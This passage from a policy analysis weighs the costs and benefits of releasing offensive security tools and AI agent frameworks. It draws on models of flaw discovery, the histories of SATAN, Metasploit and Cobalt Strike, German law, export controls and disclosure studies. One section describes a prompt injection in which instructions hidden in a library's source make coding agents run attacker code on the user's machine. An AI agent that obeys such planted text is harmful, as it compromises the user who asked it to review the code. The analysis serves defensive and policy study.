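The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws and each side finds two, the defender has missed 80%, so the attacker can expect 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 usable flaws. The middle column below continues this example. The right-hand column adds a delay in installing fixes, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula leaves out, assuming that users fix only half of the flaws the defender found before an attack.

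| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Usable flaws if all fixes arrive in time | Usable flaws if half the fixes arrive in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

When attackers and defenders search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives attackers more to use. Once defenders have found more than half of the flaws, attackers' opportunities shrink.

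The effect of helping both sides equally therefore depends on how well people have already searched the software. If a framework doubles the number of flaws each side finds from two to four, the number of usable flaws rises from 1.6 to 2.4. If it doubles each side's finds from four to eight, the number of usable flaws falls from 2.4 to 1.6. In this model, doubling helps the attacker whenever each side was previously finding less than a third of the flaws. The same release could harm neglected software but benefit software that its owners test heavily.

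It is hard to know which case applies, because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains and programmers keep adding new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run if they can find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

They also note that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which favours the defender. If each side finds the same two flaws and the defender fixes both, the attacker has none left to use. The challenge showed some sign of this. Woeste reports that some projects fixed flaws before anyone had reported them, probably because the teams had already sent the projects test harnesses that exposed the same flaws. This is a decent argument for publishing a tool that finds flaws, provided that defenders run it. If an attacker finds five flaws and the defender never looks, the attacker can use all five. Murphy and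 Stone doubt the long-run argument for this reason.

### Finding flaws faster than people install fixes

After a defender finds a flaw, someone has to write a patch, the maintainer has to accept it, and every user has to install it. When only half the fixes are installed in time, as in the right-hand column, more searching never reduces the number of usable flaws. For defenders to gain the advantage in this model, users must install fixes for more than half of the discovered flaws before attackers exploit them.

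The patch rates for flaws found by the challenge's successors are not very reassuring. At the time of Woeste's article, maintainers had patched 58% of FuzzingBrain's 62 flaws and 36% of Team Atlanta's 25, though some of the unpatched flaws may have been recent finds. Alex Stamos, Kevin Mandia and Morgan Adamski warned in an interview with Otto (2026), *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Agents that write patches can make fixes available sooner, but users who haven't installed the update, such as a hospital, are still vulnerable.

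### Attacks on the defensive agents

Agents that read code can also be attacked through it. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, demonstrated such an attack on Claude Code and Codex. They used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a language model will read. They put the instructions in the source code of a third-party library, a package that other programs reuse. When a user asked the agent to check the library for security problems, the agent ran the attacker's code on the user's machine.

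Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* lists the models involved as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. According to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*, the attack works when the agents are in modes that let them approve their own commands.

Milanov and Khlaaf believe that changes to the model cannot solve the problem, because language models can't distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions. They advise against using any agent that reads untrusted material and can also run arbitrary code. That advice is hard to follow with repair agents, which have to build and test the patched program. Source-code access and testing make a framework more useful for defence, but they also expose its users to this attack. Maintainers who check only their own code face less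 risk. However, 32 of the 48 scored tasks in the challenge involved examining a recent change, and in a real project a stranger may have written that change.

Attackers' agents read untrusted material too, so a target could in principle plant instructions for them. But an attacker can run an agent on a rented server that holds nothing valuable, while a defender's agent may have access to the systems it protects. In the net-effect model, planted instructions probably lower v, the value to each legitimate user, more than they lower h, the harm from each malicious one.

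The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it would succeed against a careful user. GitHub recommends running its agent in an isolated environment, and its tools can prompt the user for permission before a potentially destructive action. AI Now warns that busy users may approve these requests without proper thought. Isolation looks like the better protection because it limits what the agent can damage, though it can't stop hidden instructions from making the agent overlook a flaw or write a bad patch.

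## Penetration-testing tools before AI: SATAN, Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

The idea of leaving the most dangerous part out of a security tool predates the AI Cyber Challenge. In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that searched whole networks for weaknesses but did not break in. Metasploit, released in 2003, is also free and does break in. Cobalt Strike, released in 2012, helps a user who already has a foothold in a network, and its makers sell it only to buyers they have checked. All three are useful to penetration testers and criminals for the same reasons, so they are the nearest precedents for offensive agent frameworks.

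### SATAN and the attacks that did not come

Fisher's *A Look at SATAN*, written for the US government security team CIAC, describes how the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN) moved systematically through part of the internet and probed every machine that responded. For each weakness it recognised, SATAN gave the user a tutorial explaining the problem, its possible consequences and how to fix it. *What SATAN Is* (1995), the developers' own description, stresses that the tool reported problems "without actually exploiting them".

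Farmer and Venema released SATAN in stages. According to a schedule in *Summary*, a post to a mailing list for system administrators, selected experts would get a test version on 24 February 1995. Selected major sites would get a later version on 15 March, when the documentation would also become public. Everyone else would get the program on 5 April. The early copies allowed outsiders to prepare. The CERT Coordination Center, a US team that issues security warnings, examined a test version and published an advisory, *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), two days before the public release.

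The press was alarmed anyway. On the day of the release, The Independent wrote that SATAN would put "enormous power into the hands of malicious hackers", and quoted an industry newspaper that had compared releasing it to mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, attributes a nearly identical comparison to the Oakland Tribune.

The internet was still working two days after SATAN's release, and Klaus (1995), in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, mocked the predicted hordes of hackers. Klaus argued that they would not want the program because it needed 32 megabytes of memory, crashed on a machine with 16, and required other software to be installed first. But Klaus was promoting a rival scanner and had a reason to belittle SATAN, and two days after a release is too soon to judge it. O'Reilly later published a guide to SATAN for network administrators, which suggests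 that some of them wanted to use it.

SATAN is therefore decent evidence against the prediction of immediate disaster, but much weaker evidence that publication did good. Showing that it did good would require a count of the break-ins and repairs that followed, and none seems to exist. The obstacles Klaus listed were also temporary, because 32 megabytes of memory soon became ordinary. Developers who are now reassured by the cost or hardware needs of running an agent could see those barriers disappear in the same way.

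### Metasploit and reusable exploits

Administrators could use SATAN to find servers that looked vulnerable. To prove that a server was vulnerable, a tester needed an exploit, and often had to find one on the internet, check it for hidden malicious code and rewrite it for the job. Metasploit, founded by HD Moore, put exploits into a common format so that people could reuse them.

Metasploit separates the exploit, which gets through a flaw, from the payload, the code that runs afterwards. A user picks an exploit, a payload and a target, and Metasploit combines them into an attack. If ten exploits all work with ten payloads, they make 100 possible attacks. Someone who writes an eleventh exploit can use the existing payloads without writing more code.

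Defenders had good reasons to adopt Metasploit. A scanner may report a flaw that another setting makes impossible to exploit, while a working exploit proves that the flaw is exploitable. The tester can run the same exploit after the repair to see whether it still works. Happe and colleagues name Metasploit as a standard industry tool and credit it with making exploits available to many more people, but they do not estimate how many of those people were defenders.

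Metasploit's popularity with testers has also helped attackers, because traces of such a widely used tool do little to identify who used it. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that the hacking group Turla had spent two years using Metasploit for its first step into a network. If the attack failed, Turla could leave, and the victim would find only traces of a tool that anybody might have used. Turla could presumably have written its own software, but that would have been easier to recognise. Even a group with good private tools can therefore gain from a public one, so such a group's prior availability (b in the net-effect model) is lower than its technical skill suggests.

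### Cobalt Strike's paying customers and its pirates

Cobalt Strike simulates an intruder who has already broken into a network. The user sends commands to compromised machines, tries to reach others, and sees whether the defenders notice. Its makers have never released it as a free public project, so it is a useful test of whether selling only to vetted buyers keeps a tool away from criminals.

Criminals altered older versions of Cobalt Strike to run without a licence. Attackers used one of these copies against Ireland's public health service in 2021. Microsoft says they hijacked more than 80% of its IT system, which forced an organisation of over 100,000 people offline. In *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools*, Microsoft also associates these copies with families of ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. It links those families to more than 68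 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries, though this does not prove that the attackers used Cobalt Strike in every case.

A seller can check every buyer carefully and still lose control of the software. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, notes that attackers can buy a tool, steal the software or its licence, or crack a trial version. After one leak, the thief can copy the software for everyone else. If a tool has 1,000 customers, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 99%. Vetting can still delay criminals' access to new features, since the cracked copies were old versions.

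In 2023 Microsoft, Fortra (Cobalt Strike's owner) and Health-ISAC (a group through which healthcare organisations share security information) went to court to get unlicensed copies of the tool off the internet. SANS's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023) reports that a court order let them seize internet domains associated with criminal use. A SANS editor sensibly notes that criminals who share a platform to save money are also easier to disrupt.

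Fortra, unlike the developer of ARTEX, had never given the public permission to copy its software. ThreatBook should be in the same position as Fortra with its closed edition of CyberStrikeAI.

Two years later, Fortra reported in *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80%. The partners had seized more than 200 domains, and the average time from detecting a copy to taking it down was less than a week in the US and less than two weeks worldwide. In July 2024, police in a separate operation, Morpheus, reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them (86%) went offline.

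The 80% figure is hard to interpret because Fortra gives neither the starting number nor the final one, and does not explain how it counted. It probably counted servers visible on the internet, since it was trying to remove servers and domains. If so, a criminal who hid a server better or switched to another tool would count as a success, even though the attacks might continue as before. Sharma reports in *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* that the security company Recorded Future expected attackers to make more use of newer open-source alternatives, such as Sliver and Mythic. Fortra says that criminals now abuse Cobalt Strike far less often, but publishes no count of attacks.

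Even so, a fall of this size suggests that an owner can make a leaked tool harder to use, though no one has shown this for ARTEX. That fall took a court order, years of takedown notices, and police in seven countries, which few people who publish a framework in their spare time could organise.

### How far attackers rely on public tools

Arguments about such tools long rested on personal experience. In *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020), Litvak, then at the security company Intezer, tried to supply some data. Litvak compiled public hacking libraries into the many forms their code can take and searched a large collection of malware for matches, covering 80 projects. According to The Daily Swig, published reports supplied another 29 tools, which would bring the total to 109, but *Malware gangs love open source* (2020) puts it at 129.

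The users ranged from ransomware gangs to government agencies. The most popular tools were memory injection code, which hides a malicious program inside the memory of a legitimate one, and remote access trojans, which let an intruder control a machine from a distance. Litvak also found large differences in skill. Some groups pasted in code they barely understood and forgot to remove telltale text, while others adapted it or built it carefully into their own tools. Criminal gangs have smaller budgets than state agencies, and Litvak thinks this gives them a strong reason to use free code.

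The study showed that attackers use public tools widely. Like the reports on ARTEX, it did not show what attackers would have done without those tools. It covered only malware that somebody had caught, so it is weak evidence of the share of all attacks that depend on public code. The study did not examine legitimate use.

A better study would follow particular groups before and after they gained or lost access to a tool. The campaign against cracked Cobalt Strike was a good opportunity to do this. If Fortra had published the number of attacks by groups that lost their servers, and the tools they used next, it would be much clearer whether removing a tool reduces crime or just leads criminals to switch software.

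AI agents have not made the older tools obsolete. MITRE's entry, last updated in May 2026, includes a breach of Mexican government systems by an attacker who used both AI and publicly available tools. An agent that can run existing scanners and exploits makes them useful to more people. A tool that looked safe to publish when using it required expertise may therefore do more harm later, even if its developers never change it.

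### Training defenders or subsidising attackers

Litvak describes a long dispute among security specialists over whether to publish such tools. Supporters say that public tools teach defenders how attacks work, keep penetration testers up to date, and attract newcomers to an understaffed profession. Opponents answer that publication gives attackers free software they would otherwise have to spend money developing. Litvak found very little evidence for either view.

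Supporters also argue that a public tool pressures the owners and makers of weak products to fix them. This pressure works best when the tool exposes a particular flaw that somebody can fix by a deadline. It works less well for a remote access trojan, which an intruder can use no matter which flaw let them in.

The training argument is reasonable but does not cover everything people publish. Students can learn a technique from a short program that demonstrates it, and they do not need a polished product with every feature for a real intrusion. Litvak doubted the benefit of complete kits for this reason, telling The Daily Swig that they "pack all the features you need for your next intrusion". Agent frameworks such as ARTEX are closer to complete kits than to classroom examples. Happe and colleagues cite two papers on teaching hacking. Both conclude that defenders need the training but that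 schools should add codes of conduct, supervision and certification, none of which come with a downloaded tool.

There is some evidence that publication helps defenders, who can read public code and write rules that detect it inside malware. Intezer used this method in June 2020 to find tools of the Lazarus hacking group that other products had almost entirely missed. An attacker who saves money by copying a library therefore runs some risk of detection. How much this offsets the savings is unknown, and the rules will also set off alarms during authorised tests.

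### Germany's law against hacking tools

Germany tried to deal with the problem through criminal law. Since August 2007, section 202c of its criminal code has set a penalty of up to a year in prison for preparing a computer crime by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit one. Security specialists objected that a program's purpose depends on who is using it. They were also worried because the government had said the law could cover a program even if crime was not its only purpose.

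Three people challenged the law before the Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court. One managed a penetration-testing company, another used Linux with the network scanner nmap, and the third was a professor who gave students security tools and put the tools online. The professor believed that a few students used them illegally, and had heard of such cases. This is a small example of the equal-uplift problem, because the same tools could help honest and dishonest students alike.

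In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the court declined to take up the complaints because it found that the law did not apply to what the three were doing. It read "purpose" narrowly. A developer must have made or changed the program intending to commit these crimes, and that intention must be outwardly visible, for instance in the design or in marketing clearly aimed at illegal use. A dual-use tool falls outside the law even if it is especially suitable for crime. The court also accepted that testers may obtain real malware for a test the system's owner has approved, since they are not preparing a crime.

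This protects most honest developers but does little to restrict offensive frameworks. ARTEX would probably be lawful to publish in Germany under the court's reasoning, because its developer presented it as software for learning and authorised testing. A criminal who published the same code and advertised it for crime might go to prison. The law can therefore deter people from openly selling crime tools, but it doesn't help a well-meaning developer decide whether release is wise.

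The Register (2009) judged that the law had not reduced the spread of hacking tools in Germany or anywhere else, and had left honest specialists unsure of their legal position. The law had been in force for less than two years, but it could not stop Germans from downloading tools from other countries, as the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court.

Despite the court's decision, Germany's computing society, Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), still objects to section 202c and the related offences, which it says discourage outsiders from reporting flaws. The court's reassurance applied to testers with the owner's consent, which uninvited researchers lack. heise online's *Hacker Paragraph* reports that the head of the national cybersecurity agency wants to protect such researchers from prosecution. Kipker's *The new cybercriminal law* examines a draft reform that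 would change the neighbouring sections but leave 202c as it is.

### Export controls that began with surveillance software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate their controls on exports of weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members agreed to require a government licence for exporting tools connected with "intrusion software", meaning software that evades monitoring or protection to take data or change what a program does. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the change to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were using Western products to spy on dissidents.

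The control applied to systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and to the technology for developing such software, but not to the software itself. Security companies feared that this would cover much of their ordinary work. When the US proposed its own version in May 2015, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that commercial penetration-testing products would need licences. A researcher might also have needed a licence to share an exploit with a foreign colleague.

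In *Information Security Controls* (2021), the bureau says it received almost 300 comments. Critics called the rule too broad, complained about the number of licences it would require, and warned that it could cripple legitimate research. The US withdrew the proposal and asked the other members to change the text. They refused in 2016 but agreed in December 2017. The revised control concentrates on software that commands and controls intrusion software, and its section on technology exempts exchanges made to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks.

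The US rule took effect on 7 March 2022 (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022, *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule*). It includes an exception that allows exports to most destinations without an individual licence, with tighter limits for some governments and countries. An exporter cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a system without the owner's permission.

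US export regulations do not cover publicly available software, so a developer who publishes a framework to everyone, including criminals, does not need a licence under the rule, but one who sends it privately to a few chosen foreign testers may have to check whether the controls apply. That makes sense for a rule aimed at companies that sell spying equipment to governments, but it gives developers of free frameworks no reason to restrict access and may slightly discourage them from doing so.

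The US took more than eight years to turn the Wassenaar decision into a working rule, whereas ARTEX was withdrawn 74 days after publication.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

In ordinary use, the older tools generally automated parts of an attack and left a person to decide what to do after each one.

| Tool | What the software does | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| SATAN | Scans a network and reports weaknesses | Finds an exploit and breaks in |
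| Metasploit | Runs an exploit and a payload | Chooses both, picks the target and interprets the result |
| Cobalt Strike | Carries out commands on machines the user controls | Gets in and decides what to do next |
| An agent framework such as ARTEX | Chooses tools, runs them, reads the results and decides what to do next | States the goal and connects a model |

The decisions in the right-hand column used to require skill. Metasploit saved its users from writing exploits, but they still had to know which one to try and what to do after it worked. Happe and colleagues add that people who learned this through long professional training usually picked up some ethics too, and that newcomers who rely on an agent may miss both the skill and the ethics. They argue that older tools removed only some of the limits on misuse. Metasploit made exploits available to more people, but it had a fixed set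 of modules and its users chose the targets. With agents, the number of capable users, the range of possible actions and the effects on the target all become hard to predict at once.

Server takedowns, which helped limit criminal use of Cobalt Strike, are less effective when attacks are faster. Taking down a criminal's server within a week can protect later victims, but Storm-0940 used ARTEX to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Detection rules that recognise a public code library may also work less well if the agent writes new code during the intrusion, as Italy's cybersecurity agency has seen agents do.

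SATAN could already scan a whole network in 1995, but a person still had to break into the weak machines it found. Suppose a scan finds 1,000 such machines and each takes an hour to break into. One person working 40 hours a week would need 25 weeks, and many of the owners might have repaired their machines by then. Fifty agents working at the same speed would finish in 20 hours. These numbers are invented, and real agents often fail, as the one in the Hermes case did. But things stayed calm after SATAN's release partly because few people had the time and skill to use what it found, and an agent framework supplies some of both.

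## Publishing software vulnerabilities and exploits

Metasploit depends on people publishing exploits, and security specialists have debated for decades when to publish them. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that AI researchers have borrowed many of their ideas about publication from this debate. The debate has also led to studies that count attacks before and after publication, which are missing from the history of hacking tools.

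### Secrecy, full disclosure and deadlines

A person who finds a flaw in someone else's software can keep it secret. The case for secrecy is that publication helps attackers immediately, while users can do little until the maker releases a patch. The finder can also profit from secrecy by selling the flaw. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) puts the price of a zero-day, a flaw that is not yet public, at between $5,000 and $500,000, and notes that some firms sell exploits only to confidential clients.

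Full disclosure arose in reaction to secrecy. Researchers post the details of a flaw on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with a working exploit and sometimes before any patch exists. They argue that attackers may already know about the flaw, and that a company has little reason to hurry to fix it if nobody else can see it.

Coordinated disclosure keeps some of this pressure on the company but gives it time to write a patch first. The finder reports the flaw privately, then publishes once a patch is ready or a deadline has passed. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models how a public body can use the deadline to influence how fast and how well a company writes its patch. A long deadline removes the urgency, and a short one may leave users with a public flaw and no patch. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase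 with vulnerability disclosure?*, report that an earlier version of this analysis favoured neither secrecy nor instant disclosure. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that early disclosure led companies to release patches sooner, which suggests that they respond to pressure.

### One patch for everyone

Publishing a flaw gives attackers and defenders the same information, but defenders can often do more with it. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that many programs install updates automatically. One company's patch can then protect millions of machines.

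Locks lack this advantage. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the locks one building at a time, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

### Does finding flaws leave fewer for attackers?

Publication makes most sense if an attacker would have found the same flaw anyway. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, turned this into a condition. Disclosing a flaw lowers the expected cost of break-ins only if:

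p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

Here p is the chance that a malicious person rediscovers the flaw, C_private is the damage while only a few attackers know about it, and C_public is the damage after everybody does. Publishing causes C_public for certain, while staying silent causes both C_private and C_public with probability p. If C_private were $2 million and C_public $10 million, publishing would reduce the expected damage only if p were above 83%.

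Rescorla estimated p from how fast researchers were using up the supply of flaws. Two people searching a program will often find the same flaw if few are left, but rarely if the supply is practically endless. The data came from the 1,391 usable entries in a US government index of published flaws, downloaded in May 2003. In four programs, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, the rate of discovery did not fall significantly as the program aged. When Rescorla grouped the flaws by the year programmers had introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

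Even with assumptions that exaggerated the decline, finding half the flaws took about three years (the paper gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another). Rescorla then counted future harm as slightly less important than present harm, as economists usually do. At a discount of 3% a year, disclosure was worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker would do at least 12% more harm than discovery by an honest researcher. Rescorla doubted that it would, partly because some observers thought attackers' secrets leaked within about a month.

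Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* found more encouraging results for OpenBSD, a free operating system. Over 7.5 years and fifteen versions, it found strong statistical evidence that reports of flaws were declining. The decline was slow, since 62% of the flaws reported had been there from the start. Ozment's earlier *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* had predicted a faster one. Shi, Zou and colleagues' *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox web browser. Both became more secure, though today's developers do not necessarily write safer code.

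These results conflict less than they seem to. Rescorla found no clear trend, but the data were noisy and could have hidden a slow one. OpenBSD is a favourable case, because its developers are known for close code review. Searching for flaws probably does deplete them in some well-maintained programs, but it may not in others.

AI may change this, because new methods can find flaws in programs that people have already searched thoroughly. *OpenBSD ftpd* (ai × security, 2026) describes how a blogger used OpenAI's Codex to find a 29-year-old bug in OpenBSD, after reading that Mythos, the model behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing, had found a 27-year-old flaw. A personal blog is weak evidence, and an old bug is not always exploitable. Still, if automated tools lead attackers and defenders to the same flaws, as Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest they may, p will rise and strengthen the case for disclosure.

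### Attacks before and after publication

In a 2006 study, Arora and colleagues counted attempts to exploit 328 flaws on 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so attacks are easy to recognise. The records covered nine separate weeks in 2002 and 2003. In the simplest comparison, publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per machine per day, while releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48. Patching a secret flaw, which also reveals it, added 0.25, but that increase could have been due to chance.

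Only 44 of the flaws attracted any attacks, so a few popular ones had a large effect on the averages. The results also depended on the method. Patches were associated with more attacks on already public flaws in one regression, but with fewer in another that accounted for the passage of time. The honeypots missed attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and attempts on a decoy are weak evidence of how many real attacks succeed.

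Bilge and Dumitras used data from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software between 2008 and 2011, including records of the programs people had downloaded. By checking when malicious files first appeared, they identified 18 zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploited before disclosure. Eleven of these had not been known to be zero-days. The attacks before disclosure lasted 312 days on average and up to 30 months. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

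The 312 days count against Rescorla's view that attackers soon lose their secrets, and so raise the estimate of C_private. The rise in attacks after disclosure suggests that C_public is larger still, at least by number of attacks. But attacks differ in how much damage they do. Fifteen of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines while they were secret, and a spy who reads one company's plans may do more damage than thousands of attacks on home computers. Bilge and Dumitras also chose flaws that attackers had already found, so p is 1 and disclosure gives defenders their first chance to respond. Rescorla's warning is mainly about flaws that nobody is known to be exploiting.

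*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared full disclosure with more limited disclosure. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks that reached more of the possible targets, but it did not change the total volume of attacks. This is compatible with the 100,000-fold rise, because Bilge and Dumitras compared secret flaws with public ones, while Mitra and Ransbotham compared two ways of making a flaw public. Disclosure can greatly increase attacks even if the method of disclosure mostly affects when attacks happen. Timing still matters, because an attack does more damage before most users have installed the patch.

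Rescorla cites earlier work by Browne and colleagues, which found that break-ins stayed fairly rare when attackers had only a description of a flaw, and rose dramatically once there were tools to exploit it. This is the most relevant finding for agent frameworks, because an agent that can write an exploit from a description can supply those tools for many flaws.

### ProxyLogon and GitHub's new rules

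On 2 March 2021 Microsoft patched four flaws, later known as ProxyLogon, that attackers were already using against Exchange Server, its email software for organisations. The following week Nguyen Jang, an independent researcher, put a program on GitHub that combined two of the flaws into an attack. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the program within hours, according to Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github*.

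Dark Reading called the code the first fully functional public exploit for the flaws and reported that at least ten advanced hacking groups were already attacking them. Jang said the code would not run correctly as published. Malwarebytes (2021) reports that it needed only slight modification, a step that would stop some amateurs but few competent programmers.

Jang argued that the exploit would push organisations to install the patch. In CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security agreed that exploit code can do this, while other analysts pointed out that small organisations lacked the staff to patch quickly. Matt Graeber of Red Canary thought researchers should study an exploit privately and publish advice on defending against it. In *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*, the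 security company Tenable objected that removing the code kept defenders from analysing it while attackers carried on.

The groups already breaking into Exchange servers had little need for Jang's program. It would have helped less capable criminals, and perhaps defenders who wanted to test their own servers. Nobody seems to have measured how many people in either group used it, so it is unclear whether removing it did more good than harm.

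GitHub had justified the removal by citing its ban on active exploits. The following month it proposed clearer rules and asked for comments. It announced the final version in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). The new rules explicitly allow dual-use security research, and GitHub assumes that people who publish it mean well. The rules forbid using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as downtime or data loss. Users can appeal if GitHub restricts their work.

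The exception for widespread abuse is narrow. GitHub may restrict dual-use material in "rare cases of very widespread abuse", to disrupt a current attack that uses the site to deliver exploits or malware. It usually requires visitors to log in, and removes material completely only as a last resort. The restrictions are temporary where feasible, and GitHub says they are not meant to purge every copy from the site. Under this wording, Jang's program might well have stayed online. Attackers were exploiting the same flaws, but they were not necessarily using GitHub to deliver the attack.

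### What has happened under the rules in 2026

In June 2026 an anonymous researcher called bikini published exploits for unpatched flaws in at least 15 software products without warning the makers. According to SC Media's *Anonymous researcher dumps zero-day exploits for multiple software products* (2026), attackers were soon using at least two of the flaws. The exploits had been on GitHub but are no longer there. SC Media does not say who removed them, so GitHub may or may not have been applying its rules.

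The owners of the agent frameworks ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI took down their projects, but copies stayed on GitHub. There seem to be no reports that GitHub used its widespread-abuse exception against either one.

That fits the wording of the rules. An attacker can download ARTEX once and run it from a private machine, so GitHub delivers nothing during the attack. GitHub's definition of technical harm mentions data loss but not data theft, which was the main harm in the South Korean bank attacks. GitHub could read its rules more broadly, but a developer who publishes a framework should not expect the site to remove it later.

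### Why a software flaw is a poor model for an agent

Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020 that lessons from software disclosure do not automatically transfer to AI research. Disclosing software flaws often favours defenders because the flaws can be repaired easily and completely. AI can exploit weaknesses that are harder to repair. In one of their examples, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People have good reasons to recognise each other by voice, and a software update cannot change that habit.

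Detecting the AI only partly solves the problem, because an attacker can train a system to evade a detector, and a detector that works in a laboratory may be too expensive or intrusive for ordinary telephone calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion was not a general argument for secrecy.

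Agent frameworks fall somewhere between software flaws and imitated voices. Attacks that use them mostly target computers, which people can patch, but publishing a framework does not reveal what to patch.

| What becomes public | What defenders have to do | How the protection spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a widely used program | Write one patch | Through updates, often automatic |
| A way to copy master keys | Replace the locks | One building at a time |
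| A way to imitate voices | Stop trusting voices on the telephone | Through changes in habits |
| An offensive agent framework | Find and repair whatever the agent could exploit | Through updates for shared software, otherwise one organisation at a time |

Some weaknesses the agents exploit have no patch, such as the common passwords that Storm-0940 tries. Shevlane and Dafoe give weak passwords as an example of human behaviour that is hard to change, even within computer security.

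### Publishing the flaws and keeping the agent

A defender of release can reply that an agent can find many flaws, even if releasing it doesn't disclose a specific one. The AI Cyber Challenge supports this. So does bikini's collection, since the researcher claims to have found the flaws with AI models, according to SC Media. One was in libssh2, a library that other programs use to make secure connections, and its developers have since added a fix to the code. If an agent finds hundreds of flaws like that, patching them could protect far more people than any single disclosure.

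This is a good argument for running the agent, but its developer can do that without publishing it. The developer can run it on widely used programs, report the flaws privately, and publish the details after they are patched. MobileCybench did roughly this with the 23 flaws it found. The public then gets the patches without criminals getting a new agent, though one team will search fewer programs than thousands of users would.

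Using a framework privately works less well for problems specific to one organisation, such as a default password or a carelessly configured server. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same faulty library, and each also has one weak password. One run of the agent and one patch can fix the library, but finding the passwords takes 10,000 runs, which an outsider usually has no permission to do. The companies need their own tool, so the case for releasing a framework is stronger here. But the defence then spreads as slowly as it does with locks, and an attacker with the same framework can look for companies that have not used it yet.

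### Less time between a patch and an attack

Coordinated disclosure assumes that attackers need some time to turn a published flaw into an attack. In the honeypot data from Arora and colleagues, the first attack came on average 40 days after publication when there was no patch and 16 days when there was one. They concluded that patches give attackers useful information. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the developer fixed.

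InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can now turn public clues about a flaw into working exploits. Open-source projects are especially exposed because a fix may be visible in the public code before the developers have warned anyone or released a new version. Madhavapeddy wants projects to patch and release faster. Rescorla had already mentioned rumours that attackers were studying patches to find the flaws they fixed, and agents can make that work easier and available to more people.

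The cost is better documented than the time saved. At CVE-Genie's price of $2.77 per flaw, an attacker could afford to try building an exploit from every new patch, though CVE-Genie succeeded only about half the time and in a test setting. Attackers can also skip this work by downloading ready-made exploits, as the agent in the Hermes case did.

Suppose a company installs updates two weeks after their release. If attackers need 16 days to build an exploit, the company is protected two days before they finish. If an agent needs one day, the company is exposed for 13 days. The person who found the flaw could not have prevented this by keeping it secret for longer, because the danger starts when the patch comes out.

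A framework that writes exploits therefore affects disclosures by people unconnected to it. In Rescorla's condition, it raises C_public for each new flaw, including flaws that researchers find years after the framework's release. Automatic updates lower C_public, and following the Swiss advice to install critical patches within 24 hours would remove most of the 13 days. Companies that cannot patch that fast suffer more of the harm from each disclosure, even if they never use an agent.

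## The H5N1 influenza papers and the rules for dual-use research

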